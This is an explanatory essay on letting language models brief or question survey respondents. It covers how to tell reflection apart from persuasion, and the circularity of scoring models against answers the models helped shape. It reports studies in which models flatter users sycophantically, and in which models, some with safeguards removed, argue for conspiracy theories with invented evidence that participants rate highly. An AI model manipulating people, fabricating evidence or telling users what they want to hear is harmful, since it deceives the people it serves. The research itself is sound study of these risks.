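# Language model briefings and dialogues before surveys: reflection, persuasion and circular scoring

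## Why let a language model help people think before they answer a survey

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. People ask these models moral and political questions, and researchers who study whose values the replies match usually compare them with people's survey answers. But people often answer surveys quickly, on matters they have hardly thought about. Some researchers propose letting respondents think first with the help of a language model, which can supply facts, discuss the question or ask them for their reasons. This costs little, and it does change answers. It is less clear whether the new answers are better, or whether anyone should use them to judge a language model.

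### Scoring a model against people's answers

Researchers score a model's moral or political judgments against human answers, called reference answers. Arithmetic tests don't need them because the right answer to a sum doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), opinion survey questions have no single correct answer, and a model is judged by how closely its answers match those of some group of people.

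Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used a simple version of the method. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, twenty times each, and took each model's most frequent answer. Then they compared it with the answers of 50,116 respondents. For one person and one question the score is

1 − |p − m| / R

where p is the person's answer, m is the model's answer and R is the number of answer options. If the person picks 4 on a five-point scale and the model picks 2, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Averaged over people and over the questions that every model answered, the scores ran from about 0.58 to about 0.75. These numbers sound better than they are, because a person and a model at opposite ends of a five-point scale still get 0.2.

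Yes-or-no judgments are scored differently. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. For each dilemma, they measured the gap between the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's repeated answers that did. If those shares are 80 percent and 55 percent, the gap is 0.25, which is also the average for the best single models tested. The gap was small where people nearly all agreed, but rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models where people were evenly split. Disputed questions therefore account for most of a model's score, and they are presumably also the questions on which some respondents would answer differently if they thought a little longer.

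### The PRISM survey

The clearest example of how little thought can go into a reference answer is PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers across 75 countries about what they want from AI. One question asked them to imagine they were instructing a language model how to behave and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should have. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read and classified the replies in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* The average reply was 40 words long, and the median respondent finished the whole survey of about twenty questions in 13 minutes, or about 40 seconds per question. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat the replies as "top of mind" preferences rather than deeply considered ones.

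Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. Another 23 percent asked for a model that is helpful, kind or friendly. Reflection might matter a good deal here. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. A respondent can write "friendly and truthful" in forty seconds without choosing between the two, and the PRISM replies don't show which one respondents would choose if they knew about the trade-off.

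Quick answers are still worth keeping. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think they show what people care about most when nobody is questioning them systematically, and anyone who wants a model to forecast next month's opinion poll needs such answers, including the ill-informed ones. Someone who wants a model to act on people's values has more reason to ask what people would say once they understood the trade-offs. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also warn against reading too much into the replies, because leaving out a value is not the same as rejecting it, and the differences they found between men and women or between regions might disappear under direct questioning. For future surveys, they recommend asking directly about specific values and telling people about the trade-offs.

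That recommendation requires distinguishing unaided answers, which respondents give without help from a model, from aided answers, which the same kind of respondents give after a briefing from a model or a dialogue with one.

### The deliberative poll and its price

Pollsters worried about top-of-mind answers long before chatbots existed. The *Participatory Methods Toolkit* presents the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, as a response to such answers. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab says in *What is Deliberative Polling®?* that ordinary polls pick up "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". The lab attributes this to what social scientists call rational ignorance, meaning that people have little reason to study a subject like the tax code when one person's opinion has almost no effect on policy.

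A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they deliberate. After the first questionnaire, the organisers send them briefing materials with the arguments on both sides and bring them together, typically for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, agree on questions, and put them to experts and politicians who disagree with each other. They then fill in the original questionnaire again. The lab takes the change in their answers to show what the whole public would conclude if it had the same opportunity. Some organisers add a comparison group. For a 2021 poll on climate policy, *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* compares 962 people who deliberated with 661 who only answered the questions at the start and the end, so that news events over those weeks could affect both groups.

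The claim about the whole public is hypothetical and depends on who wrote the briefing and chose the experts. How long the new opinions last may also matter, and Involve's *Deliberative Polling*, a guide for practitioners, notes that some changes tend to reverse later. Still, a deliberative poll is the most careful attempt to find out what people think after considering an issue, and cost is the main obstacle to using it more often.

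In January 1996 Fishkin brought 459 Americans to Austin, Texas. They spent four days there and up to a dozen hours in group discussion, as The Christian Science Monitor's *New Poll Shows Power Of a Little Information* reported at the time. Participedia's *1996 United States National Issues Convention Deliberative Poll* (2016) puts the cost at $3.5 million to $4 million, or roughly $8,000 per participant. Video calls and a software moderator have since removed the travel, but not the rest of the work. *Can We Deliberate, Please?* describes an online poll that Traub watched, for which recruiters contacted 30,000 people over several months and a panel of scholars checked the briefing. Traub still could not tell whether many members of his group had read it. Involve advises organisers to allow at least six months, and says these polls usually have 100 to 600 participants.

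Nobody is going to hold moderated group discussions of 1,618 moral dilemmas, but a chat with a language model needs no venue, moderator or common time slot. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans took part in an experiment on 65 policy proposals. Those who discussed the proposals with a model spent ten minutes on average and sent it between six and seven messages. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that each additional participant requires computing time rather than staff time, and that computing keeps getting cheaper.

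Ana (the invented respondent of the next few paragraphs) will not meet anyone who disagrees with her in the chat, only a program that may not describe such a person fairly. Some designers want to include other people as well as the chat. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes a system in which users first consider the topic alone, then answer an AI agent that prompts them to reflect, and also see how other users' opinions are distributed.

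### Four things a model can do before the question

Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree with this statement: "When a donated kidney could go to either of two patients, the younger one should get it, even if the older one has waited longer." Ana reads it on her phone and gives an unaided answer of 70.

The researchers might instruct a model to argue a side. It tells Ana that the younger patient stands to gain more years of life, and she raises her answer from 70 to 80. They instruct the model to argue the opposite side with another respondent who also started at 70. It argues that it is unfair to lose one's place in a queue, and he lowers his answer to 55. If the researchers assign the sides at random and find a gap like this across hundreds of people, the gap is steering, the part of a change in answers that depends on which side the model takes.

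Giving information is a milder intervention. Ana gets a briefing, as a text or from a chatbot that answers her questions, with facts and arguments about transplants, such as how long a donated kidney tends to work and how patients of different ages fare while they wait. She learns that the older patient may not survive another long wait, and she lowers her answer to 60. Nobody asked her to change her mind, but somebody chose the facts, and a briefing only about expected years of life might have led her to raise her answer instead.

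A model can also discuss the question without an assigned side, which is probably closest to what people do with chatbots at home. Hewitt and colleagues took this approach, encouraging participants to treat the model as a discussion partner and giving them an opening message they could edit. A model without instructions to take a side may still lean towards a view acquired in training. It may also lean towards Ana's view because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model might agree with her answer of 70 and offer two more arguments for it, moving her to 78, and do the same for her neighbour, who starts at 30 and ends at 22. Enríquez and colleagues count sycophancy among the main dangers of using models in public debate, because it can amplify extreme views where a deliberative poll would be expected to moderate them.

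Finally, the model can hold a Socratic dialogue, in which it asks about the respondent's reasons and offers no view of its own. The closest thing in survey practice is an AI interviewer. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, a study with 571 respondents, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer question people in Germany about migration and instructed it to stay neutral and follow up on answers without steering. They wanted to record opinions, not change them, but they imagine a respondent whose answers reveal that she took her position from her family without ever thinking it through. Discovering this could lead her to change her answer. When the model asks Ana why age should outweigh the wait, she may notice that she was picturing a child and that she feels differently about two patients aged 50 and 60, and so move from 70 to 62. Or she may find that she meant what she said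 and stay at 70, now with reasons. Questions can also influence her without the model stating an opinion, for example if it asks only how the older patient would feel.

### Measuring the change

Ana's move from 70 to 62 is a change of minus 8 points. For a whole sample, a researcher can average the changes themselves or only their sizes, ignoring direction, and the two results can be very different. After their sycophantic chats, Ana had gone up by 8 points and her neighbour had gone down by 8, so the average change is zero and the average size of the change is 8 points. A researcher who looked only at the average change would conclude that nothing had happened.

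Points are also hard to compare across surveys, because a shift of 8 points is much larger on a 10-point scale than on a 100-point scale. Researchers therefore often use standard deviation units, which express a shift as a share of the spread of answers. If answers to the kidney item have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 8 points is 0.32 units. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.6, a shift of 0.32 units would be about half a point.

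Some of the shift may not come from discussing kidneys. After ten minutes with a chatbot, people may be in a different mood or may have had time to think about the statement they saw earlier. Researchers can measure how much of the change comes from this by giving some participants a control conversation on an unrelated subject. Hewitt and colleagues assigned a quarter of their participants to talk about travel. They had a special reason to include this control because half of their topics were about how chatbots should behave, and any chat with a chatbot might teach people something about that. If answers to the kidney item fall by 2 points after a talk about travel and by 8 after a talk about transplants, discussing transplants accounts for 6 of the 8 points.

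Control groups also protect against regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme first ratings to be less extreme the second time by chance alone. A few of the people who mark 95 were annoyed that morning or slipped with their thumb, and most of those few will mark something lower next time. Chance differences in both directions roughly cancel out over a whole sample, but not when a researcher picks out the people with the strongest opinions and reports that a conversation made them more moderate. The same people might have become more moderate after chatting about beaches, so the fair comparison is with control participants who started out equally extreme.

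### Two questions about the aided answer

Suppose the controls are in order, and ten minutes with a model really did lower a typical respondent's answer from 70 to 62. The change was reflection if it came from the respondent's own weighing of reasons and facts, though reflection can also leave a view unchanged. Persuasion is a change of view that another party causes through argument or information, intentionally or not. One conversation can involve both, and an 8-point drop looks the same in either case, so further tests are needed to tell them apart.

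The other question is whether researchers may score models against aided answers. If the model in the conversation would itself answer 55, the formula of Wightman and colleagues, with 101 possible answers from 0 to 100, gives it a score of 0.85 against the respondent's unaided answer of 70 and 0.93 against the aided answer of 62. The score rises only because the model helped to change the respondent's answer, since its own answer is still 55.

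## How reflection can be told apart from persuasion

### Persuasion, manipulation and reflection

Philosophers who write about influence mostly ask how it works on a person, less often how large it is. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. A model's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, strengthen or change a user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways that tend to damage the user's decision-making. Both definitions depend on what the output is likely to do, so they apply whether or not a model can intend anything.

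A model persuades Ana rationally if it tells her accurately how many older patients die while waiting for a kidney, but manipulates her if it makes the figure up. It might also manipulate her by dwelling on a grandfather's last days until she feels guilty about her first answer. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow the ethicist Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason because the person doesn't notice it and influence that counters reason by stirring up feelings the person does notice. They admit the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

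Philosophers don't agree on what makes an influence manipulative, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. All three have counterexamples. A definition based on hidden influence covers subliminal advertising but misses nagging and guilt trips, which are easy to notice. An appeal to feelings isn't always manipulative. People who invoke the Golden Rule ask the listener to imagine being on the receiving end, which is usually fair. So a model that asks Ana to picture herself as the older patient hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

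Reflection is something the respondent does herself. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes epistemic autonomy, roughly the independence of a person's thinking, as critically weighing other people's testimony and arguments for oneself, which doesn't require ignoring them. By that standard, Ana can reflect on something a model has told her.

This is why one change can be both persuasion and reflection. Suppose Ana hadn't known how dangerous the wait is for older patients. She learns this from the model, weighs it against the extra years a younger patient would gain, and lowers her answer from 70 to 62. The change was persuasion because the model's information caused it, and reflection because she did the weighing herself. If she had lowered her answer only because the model's writing was fluent and sounded confident, it would have been persuasion without reflection.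 Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. But people may accept such reasons without inspecting them.

Researchers have to rely on indirect signs that they did. A change looks more like reflection if:

- it is the same whichever side the model takes;
- a different model produces the same change;
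- an aid written by people produces the same change;
- what the model said was accurate;
- the respondent argued back and gave reasons;
- the change lasts;
- the respondent still endorses it after learning how the researchers had instructed the model.

None of these tests is conclusive, and some are much weaker than they look.

### The side the model takes

The most informative test is probably to have the model argue both sides. Suppose researchers randomly assign 900 people to three groups of 300 and ask everyone about the kidney statement before and after a conversation. The model argues for the statement in one group, against it in another, and talks about travel in the control group. Answers shift by an average of +10, −6 and +1 points, respectively.

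Steering = (10 − (−6)) / 2 = 8

The shifts in the two arguing groups differ by 16 points, so taking a side moves answers 8 points away from the midpoint between the groups. That midpoint is +2. The control group also shifted by +1, which leaves a shift of 1 point that both conversations about transplants have in common.

Common part = (10 + (−6)) / 2 − 1 = 1

The parts add up to the original shifts: 1 + 1 + 8 = 10 for the group that heard arguments in favour, and 1 + 1 − 8 = −6 for the group that heard arguments against. Most of each shift therefore comes from steering, the part that depends on which side the model argued. If steering had been close to zero, respondents would have ended up with about the same views whichever side they heard, and it would be hard to claim that the model had persuaded them.

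However, we can't assume that the 8 points measure persuasion and the remaining point measures reflection. Suppose nobody reflected, and people moved further when they heard a stronger argument, up 9 points for the one about years of life and down 7 for the one about queueing. Adding the 1 point from the control group gives +10 and −6, the same figures as above. The common part would be half the difference in strength between the arguments, (9 − 7) / 2 = 1. The common part could also come from a bias that both sets of instructions share. If the researchers had used a child as the example of a younger patient in both, the model might mention children whichever side it took and push everyone's answers up a little. Real reflection may also leave no trace in the common part, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

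Much of the 8 points may come from reflection. A careful person who hears only good reasons for one side ought to move towards it, at least until she hears the reasons for the other. Steering shows that her answer depends on which arguments she heard, so it may not be her settled view, even if she reasoned well about all of them.

The common part is also harder to measure than steering. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, 300 people per group give a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.6 points for steering and about 2.8 points for the common part. With that margin, a common part estimated at 1 point could easily be zero.

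### What models do when nobody tells them to persuade

The 8 points measure the effect of a model instructed to argue a side. To learn how far the model would move people without that instruction, the researchers would need a fourth group that talks to a model with no assigned side. If that group's answers rose by 4 points, the researchers would know the size of the shift but, again, not its cause.

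In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) suggest that conversations in which a model is told to persuade differ from other conversations in kind as well as in strength. They started with 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, covering mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of how things work. They turned each post into a one-sentence question and used the questions to simulate 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which have both since been replaced. A model also played the user, in one of 15 styles such as argumentative or emotional. In some conversations the model answering the questions had minimal instructions, and in others it was told to convince the user that its answer was correct. Another model then labelled each reply with up to three persuasive techniques from a list of 40.

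Models used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, though they had not been instructed to persuade. Appeals to logic appeared in 69 percent of replies and framing in 34 percent. Of 372 comments that people had written under the same posts, 63 percent contained a technique. The figure for models is less alarming than it sounds because, as Poungpeth and colleagues note, a message can contain a technique without being evidently persuasive. A step-by-step explanation counts as an appeal to logic, for example, so a decent answer to the question about why more people now avoid gluten would probably qualify.

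One technique on the list, Reflective Thinking, covers questions that get users to consider their own reasons. It appeared in about 21 percent of replies under minimal instructions but only 3.7 percent under instructions to persuade, while framing rose by 18 percentage points and appeals to logic by 8. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that research which maximises persuasion bears little resemblance to everyday conversations with models. If a model has to argue for the younger patient, its replies will rarely include a question about why age should matter to Ana, although the same model might well have included one without an assigned side. The three-group experiment may therefore understate how much reflection an ordinary chat prompts.

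The size of the decline in such questions is uncertain. The labelling allowed at most three techniques per reply, so some reflective questions may have gone unlabelled in replies that used more framing and logic. The labels were also rough, and only 58 percent matched when the researchers checked them against human annotations. Because a model played the user, the audit can't show whether any of this would change a real person's mind. The audit also treats reflective questions as a form of persuasion, with some justification. In one example from the labelling instructions, a chatbot asks a smoker what is making them think about quitting now, which invites thought but also points towards quitting.

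### A different model or a human-written aid

Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4 relied most on logic and evidence, Qwen3 on affirmation and positive emotion, and GPT-5 on framing. Poungpeth and colleagues infer from this variation that persuasive tendencies come from developers' training choices rather than the technology itself. If respondents went from 70 to 62 with all five models, one company's training choices would be unlikely to explain the change.

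However, a bias that the models share could also explain their agreement. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and appeals to logic were common in all five. If every available model favours the older patient, seeing the same drop with ten of them adds little evidence. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If respondents end up at 62 with one model and a similar group ends up at 75 with another, the aided answer depends on which model the researchers chose.

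A human-written aid avoids this problem, provided its writers didn't use a model. Transplant doctors and ethicists could write a leaflet for another group of respondents, or a deliberative poll, which costs far more, could serve as the outside standard. If respondents who read the leaflet also move to 62, the change doesn't depend on anything peculiar to language models. It may still depend on a view that the doctors and ethicists hold and that also appears in the model's output, since models are trained on what people like them have written.

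A difference between the leaflet and the chat would be harder to interpret, because they differ in more than authorship. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that models changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and champion debaters did. But when the researchers limited the model to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. They attribute most of the model's advantage to the amount of information it can deliver quickly. So if a chat changes people's minds more than a leaflet does, the reason may simply be that it gave them more information. A fair comparison would need to match the amount of information and, preferably, the chance to ask questions.

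### Accuracy and omission

If Ana lowers her answer because of a false survival rate, researchers can't treat the result as her informed view, however carefully she reasoned from it. Models can argue people into false beliefs as well as out of them, so someone has to check the transcripts for false claims. But a transcript without false claims doesn't show that Ana weighed anything, and a model can mislead her using only true statements.

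Breakey calls one version of this rational manipulation. In his example, a woman with strong pro-choice views is discussing abortion with a man called Bob. She withholds some facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would mistakenly take them as a reason to doubt her position. Everything she does say is true and relevant, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey still thinks she wrongs Bob, because he can't weigh the missing facts and has no reason to suspect that she is withholding any. Jurors are in a different position because they know that the rules keep some evidence from them.

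A model that gave Ana information about expected years of life but left out deaths on the waiting list would pass an accuracy check. It is debatable whether this would be rational manipulation, because Breakey's definition requires the speaker to leave something out deliberately, and it isn't clear what that means for a model. This hardly matters for the survey, because either way her answer could change when she learned the missing fact. Researchers can test this by telling her the fact and asking again.

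A briefing can't tell respondents everything, and deciding which omissions matter requires judging which considerations are relevant, which is part of what people disagree about. Even when the facts are complete, their wording can influence people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 percent survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die.

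### Whether the respondent argued back

Someone who objects, asks for evidence and gives reasons is doing some thinking, and researchers can see this in the transcript. People may do less of it with a model than with each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote the replies to both groups, with instructions to persuade participants of the opposite of their first position, so the groups differed only in what they believed about their partner.

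People who thought they were talking to an AI openly disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino thinks they argued less because people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of doing so with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many said that it can't genuinely hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance. Arguing leads people to come up with reasons for their original view and become more attached to it, which would explain why those who argued less changed their minds more.

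Some variations on the experiment support this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or when they had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. When participants received a message but couldn't reply, the AI had no advantage over a supposed human.

Other studies have mixed results. The magazine Reason reports on a debate experiment in which people who believed their opponent was an AI also moved further towards the opponent's view. But participants guessed for themselves whether their opponent was an AI, and some who had changed their views may have preferred to think they had lost to a machine. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers a study in which the conversations worked whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT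 Change Your Mind?* also reports little evidence that people were persuaded because the source was an AI. Perhaps the label matters more for a question of taste, like when to exercise, than for a conspiracy theory, where facts can play a larger part in changing minds. Many survey questions about values fall between the two.

It isn't clear which of Tomaino's groups reflected more. The people who argued gave reasons, but mostly for what they already thought. The people who listened may have considered the other view more fairly, or they may just have gone along with it. Counting objections therefore measures resistance at least as much as thought. The length of a reply doesn't show how well someone reasoned either, since a respondent who types "ok" may have considered the matter carefully and one who types three paragraphs may have reasoned badly. In the conversations analysed for *LLMs can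 persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), both people and models used fallacious reasoning in about one turn out of six.

### Asking again

A change that disappears by the next day was probably a passing reaction to the conversation, so it makes sense to repeat the question after a few weeks. But persuasion can last too. Scientific American reports on an experiment in which a model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with more than 2,000 Americans. Their preferences moved a couple of points towards whichever candidate the model supported, and many participants still felt persuaded a month later. A change that fades isn't necessarily shallow, either. Ana might think harder about her answer of 62 than she had about 70, then forget the figures that convinced her and drift back to 70.

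Researchers can also tell respondents how they instructed the model. Breakey says that rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test", because it works only if the other person doesn't understand and consent to it. A survey can apply this test after Ana has answered 62. The researchers tell her that they had instructed the model to argue against the statement, show her what it left out, and ask whether she wants to keep her answer. If she keeps it, she has at least had a chance to look critically at how she arrived at it, which many philosophers think autonomy requires.

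She may also keep it because she doesn't want to seem inconsistent, or because the only reasons she can now think of are the ones the model gave her. The disclosure can also distort her answer in the other direction, because people who learn that a machine was instructed to persuade them may take back a change out of annoyance, even if the reasons for it were good.

Comparing the groups shows how much steering remains after the disclosure. Suppose the average shift shrinks from +10 to +7 among those who heard arguments for the statement, and from −6 to −4 among those who heard arguments against it. Steering then falls from 8 points to (7 − (−4)) / 2 = 5.5 points, so more than two thirds of it remains even though respondents know about it. Most respondents in both groups might sincerely say that the new answer is their own, and many of them would have said the same of a different answer if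 the researchers had put them in the other group.

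## Experiments in which models were told to change people's minds

The best-known experiment of this kind was about conspiracy theories, not values. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether believers would give up a theory when shown facts against it. Many psychologists doubted it, because they thought people hold such beliefs out of a need for certainty, control or a sense of being special, and refuting a theory doesn't remove that need. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had used facts that were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory and have particular evidence in mind, and a language model can respond to that evidence.

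### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones, condensed the theory into one sentence. The participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50.

The researchers then randomly assigned 60 percent of the participants to discuss their theory with the model. They gave the model each participant's reasons and rating, and told it to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The other participants had a control conversation about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. The researchers told everyone that they were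 talking to an AI, and everyone rated their theory again afterwards.

Belief fell by about 20 percent, so someone who started at 80 would typically have ended up at about 64. That is a large change for eight minutes, but it leaves them above the midpoint of the scale. In the first of the two main experiments, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory dropped below the midpoint, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Some regression to the mean was expected because the researchers selected people with high first ratings, but belief in the control groups fell by only 1 percent in the first experiment and 3 percent in the second.

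The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from their ratings right after the conversation. About 14 percent didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the average effect would have been 12.7 points, down from 16.8.

The conversations also affected beliefs that nobody had discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 other popular conspiracy theories before and after. Average belief in these fell by 3 points among people who had argued with the model about their own theory, and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later the first group was still 2.5 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, people who had discussed their theory were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it and to ignore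 or argue with people who believed it.

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims the model made in a set of example conversations covering the main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. In addition, 1.2 percent of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and the model did not significantly lower their belief in it. There were too few of these participants for this result to be reassuring. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 40 points either way.

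The effect was smaller among people who said the theory was important to their view of the world, though even those who gave it the highest importance rating lowered their belief by about 6 points more than similar people in the control group. The effect was larger among people with more trust in AI or in institutions.

### The correction

The published article contained errors, and the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to it in 2026. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the article and the analysis code applied different rules about whom to exclude, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset.

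Costello, Pennycook and Rand added a correction archive to their public data in September 2026. Their main analyses now include 2,044 conspiracy believers instead of 2,190, about 7 percent fewer, and the first experiment has 748 participants instead of 774. The corrected summary still gives a reduction in belief of about 20 percent that remained two months later. The more detailed figures above come from the original article, so their decimals may not be exact. The three researchers told Science that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

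Outside evidence is more reassuring than the researchers' own reanalysis. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Studies of other believers have found similar effects. A conversation with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief in an antisemitic conspiracy theory, compared with control conditions, among 1,224 American adults who had endorsed one. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found the same for 1,802 Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 election, whether the model tailored its arguments to their information or to their values.

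### Why it worked

Facts might explain these results, but people might also have been persuaded by the confident tone, the authority of a machine, or the length of the replies. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people that tested several such explanations by varying the conversation across eight groups.

Most of the variations made little difference. The conversations still reduced belief when the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, when the model kept its replies concise, and when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers instructed the model to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

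The instruction to persuade therefore seems to have mattered less than the counterevidence, which is an encouraging sign that people were weighing facts. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's rational, evidence-based approach. The effect was also larger among people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a measure of how willing someone is to consider evidence against their own view. But people aren't always good at explaining why they changed their minds, and it is more flattering to credit good evidence than to admit being worn down.

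Lowering belief in a conspiracy theory may also take less evidence than the 2024 conversations supplied. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers two events that were still in the news, when a model had few established facts to cite. The conversations lowered belief anyway, which the researchers see as support for the role of critical thinking. They also caution that they studied only two events, and that some unfolding conspiracies may turn out to be real. The result is consistent with the eight-group experiment, where the conversation failed only when the model gave no counterevidence, but it suggests that questioning a weak argument can be enough without a long list of facts.

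Participants in the eight-group experiment changed their minds even when they knew the model's aim, but this finding may not extend to politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion on British policy questions. Before the chat, some participants saw a card with the chatbot's exact instructions, including the position it would argue for. The researchers chose 60 policy positions on which an earlier experiment had found models to be highly persuasive, which left room for disclosure to reduce the effect. As with the AI label in Tomaino's experiments, knowing the advocate's aim may have less effect on questions of fact than on questions that involve judgments about what matters.

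### Models that argued for the conspiracy

The earlier conspiracy experiments all had the model argue against the theory, so they couldn't separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of a capable advocate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had the model argue on both sides.

Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Their average belief started near the middle of the scale, so it could move in either direction. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments the instructions allowed it to make things up. The experiments had no control group, because people who talked about something else in earlier experiments had barely changed their beliefs. Afterwards, participants who had heard arguments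 for their theory learned that the model had misled them, and had a second conversation in which a model corrected the false claims.

One participant began at 49 on the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour. The model endorsed the claim and backed it with invented evidence. By the end of the conversation, the participant's rating had risen to 99 and they were writing about standing up to people in power. The rating fell to 10 after the second conversation, which included an explanation that the trails are condensation.

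That was an extreme case, but the averages were also large.

| Model and instructions | Change after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
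| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference in size between the two directions is small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, because standard GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy in 97 percent of the conversations in which it was told to. Steering comes to about 20 points for each of the three newer models, compared with about 12 for standard GPT-4o. The newer models may be better at steering people, but the experiments weren't identical, because participants who talked to the newer models also wrote social media posts before and after the conversation.

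These shifts look even larger in standard deviations, because everyone started out uncertain and their first ratings had a standard deviation of only about 11 points. A rise of 13.6 points is 1.19 standard deviations in this experiment, but it would be 0.54 with the standard deviation of 25 points assumed for the kidney statement. Comparisons between these experiments and ordinary opinion surveys should therefore use points as well as standard deviations.

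People could not reliably tell when the model was misleading them. In the first experiment, those who heard arguments for the conspiracy rated the arguments higher than the other group did (4.1 against 3.8 on a five-point scale). They also said they had learned more new information, and their trust in AI increased more. They didn't find the model any more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest that these participants may have responded better partly because they had picked theories they found partly credible, so the arguments matched their own suspicions. The invented evidence may also have been more surprising than the truth.

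This makes a respondent's opinion of the conversation weak evidence of its quality. If a survey ends by asking "Was the chatbot fair and informative?", even a thoroughly misleading chatbot could get excellent ratings.

### What happened when the model had to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was arguing for or against the conspiracy. They used another AI system with internet access to check the claims. The share of clearly false claims in arguments for the conspiracy fell from 22.8 percent to 5.9 percent, so the model knew enough to follow the instruction most of the time.

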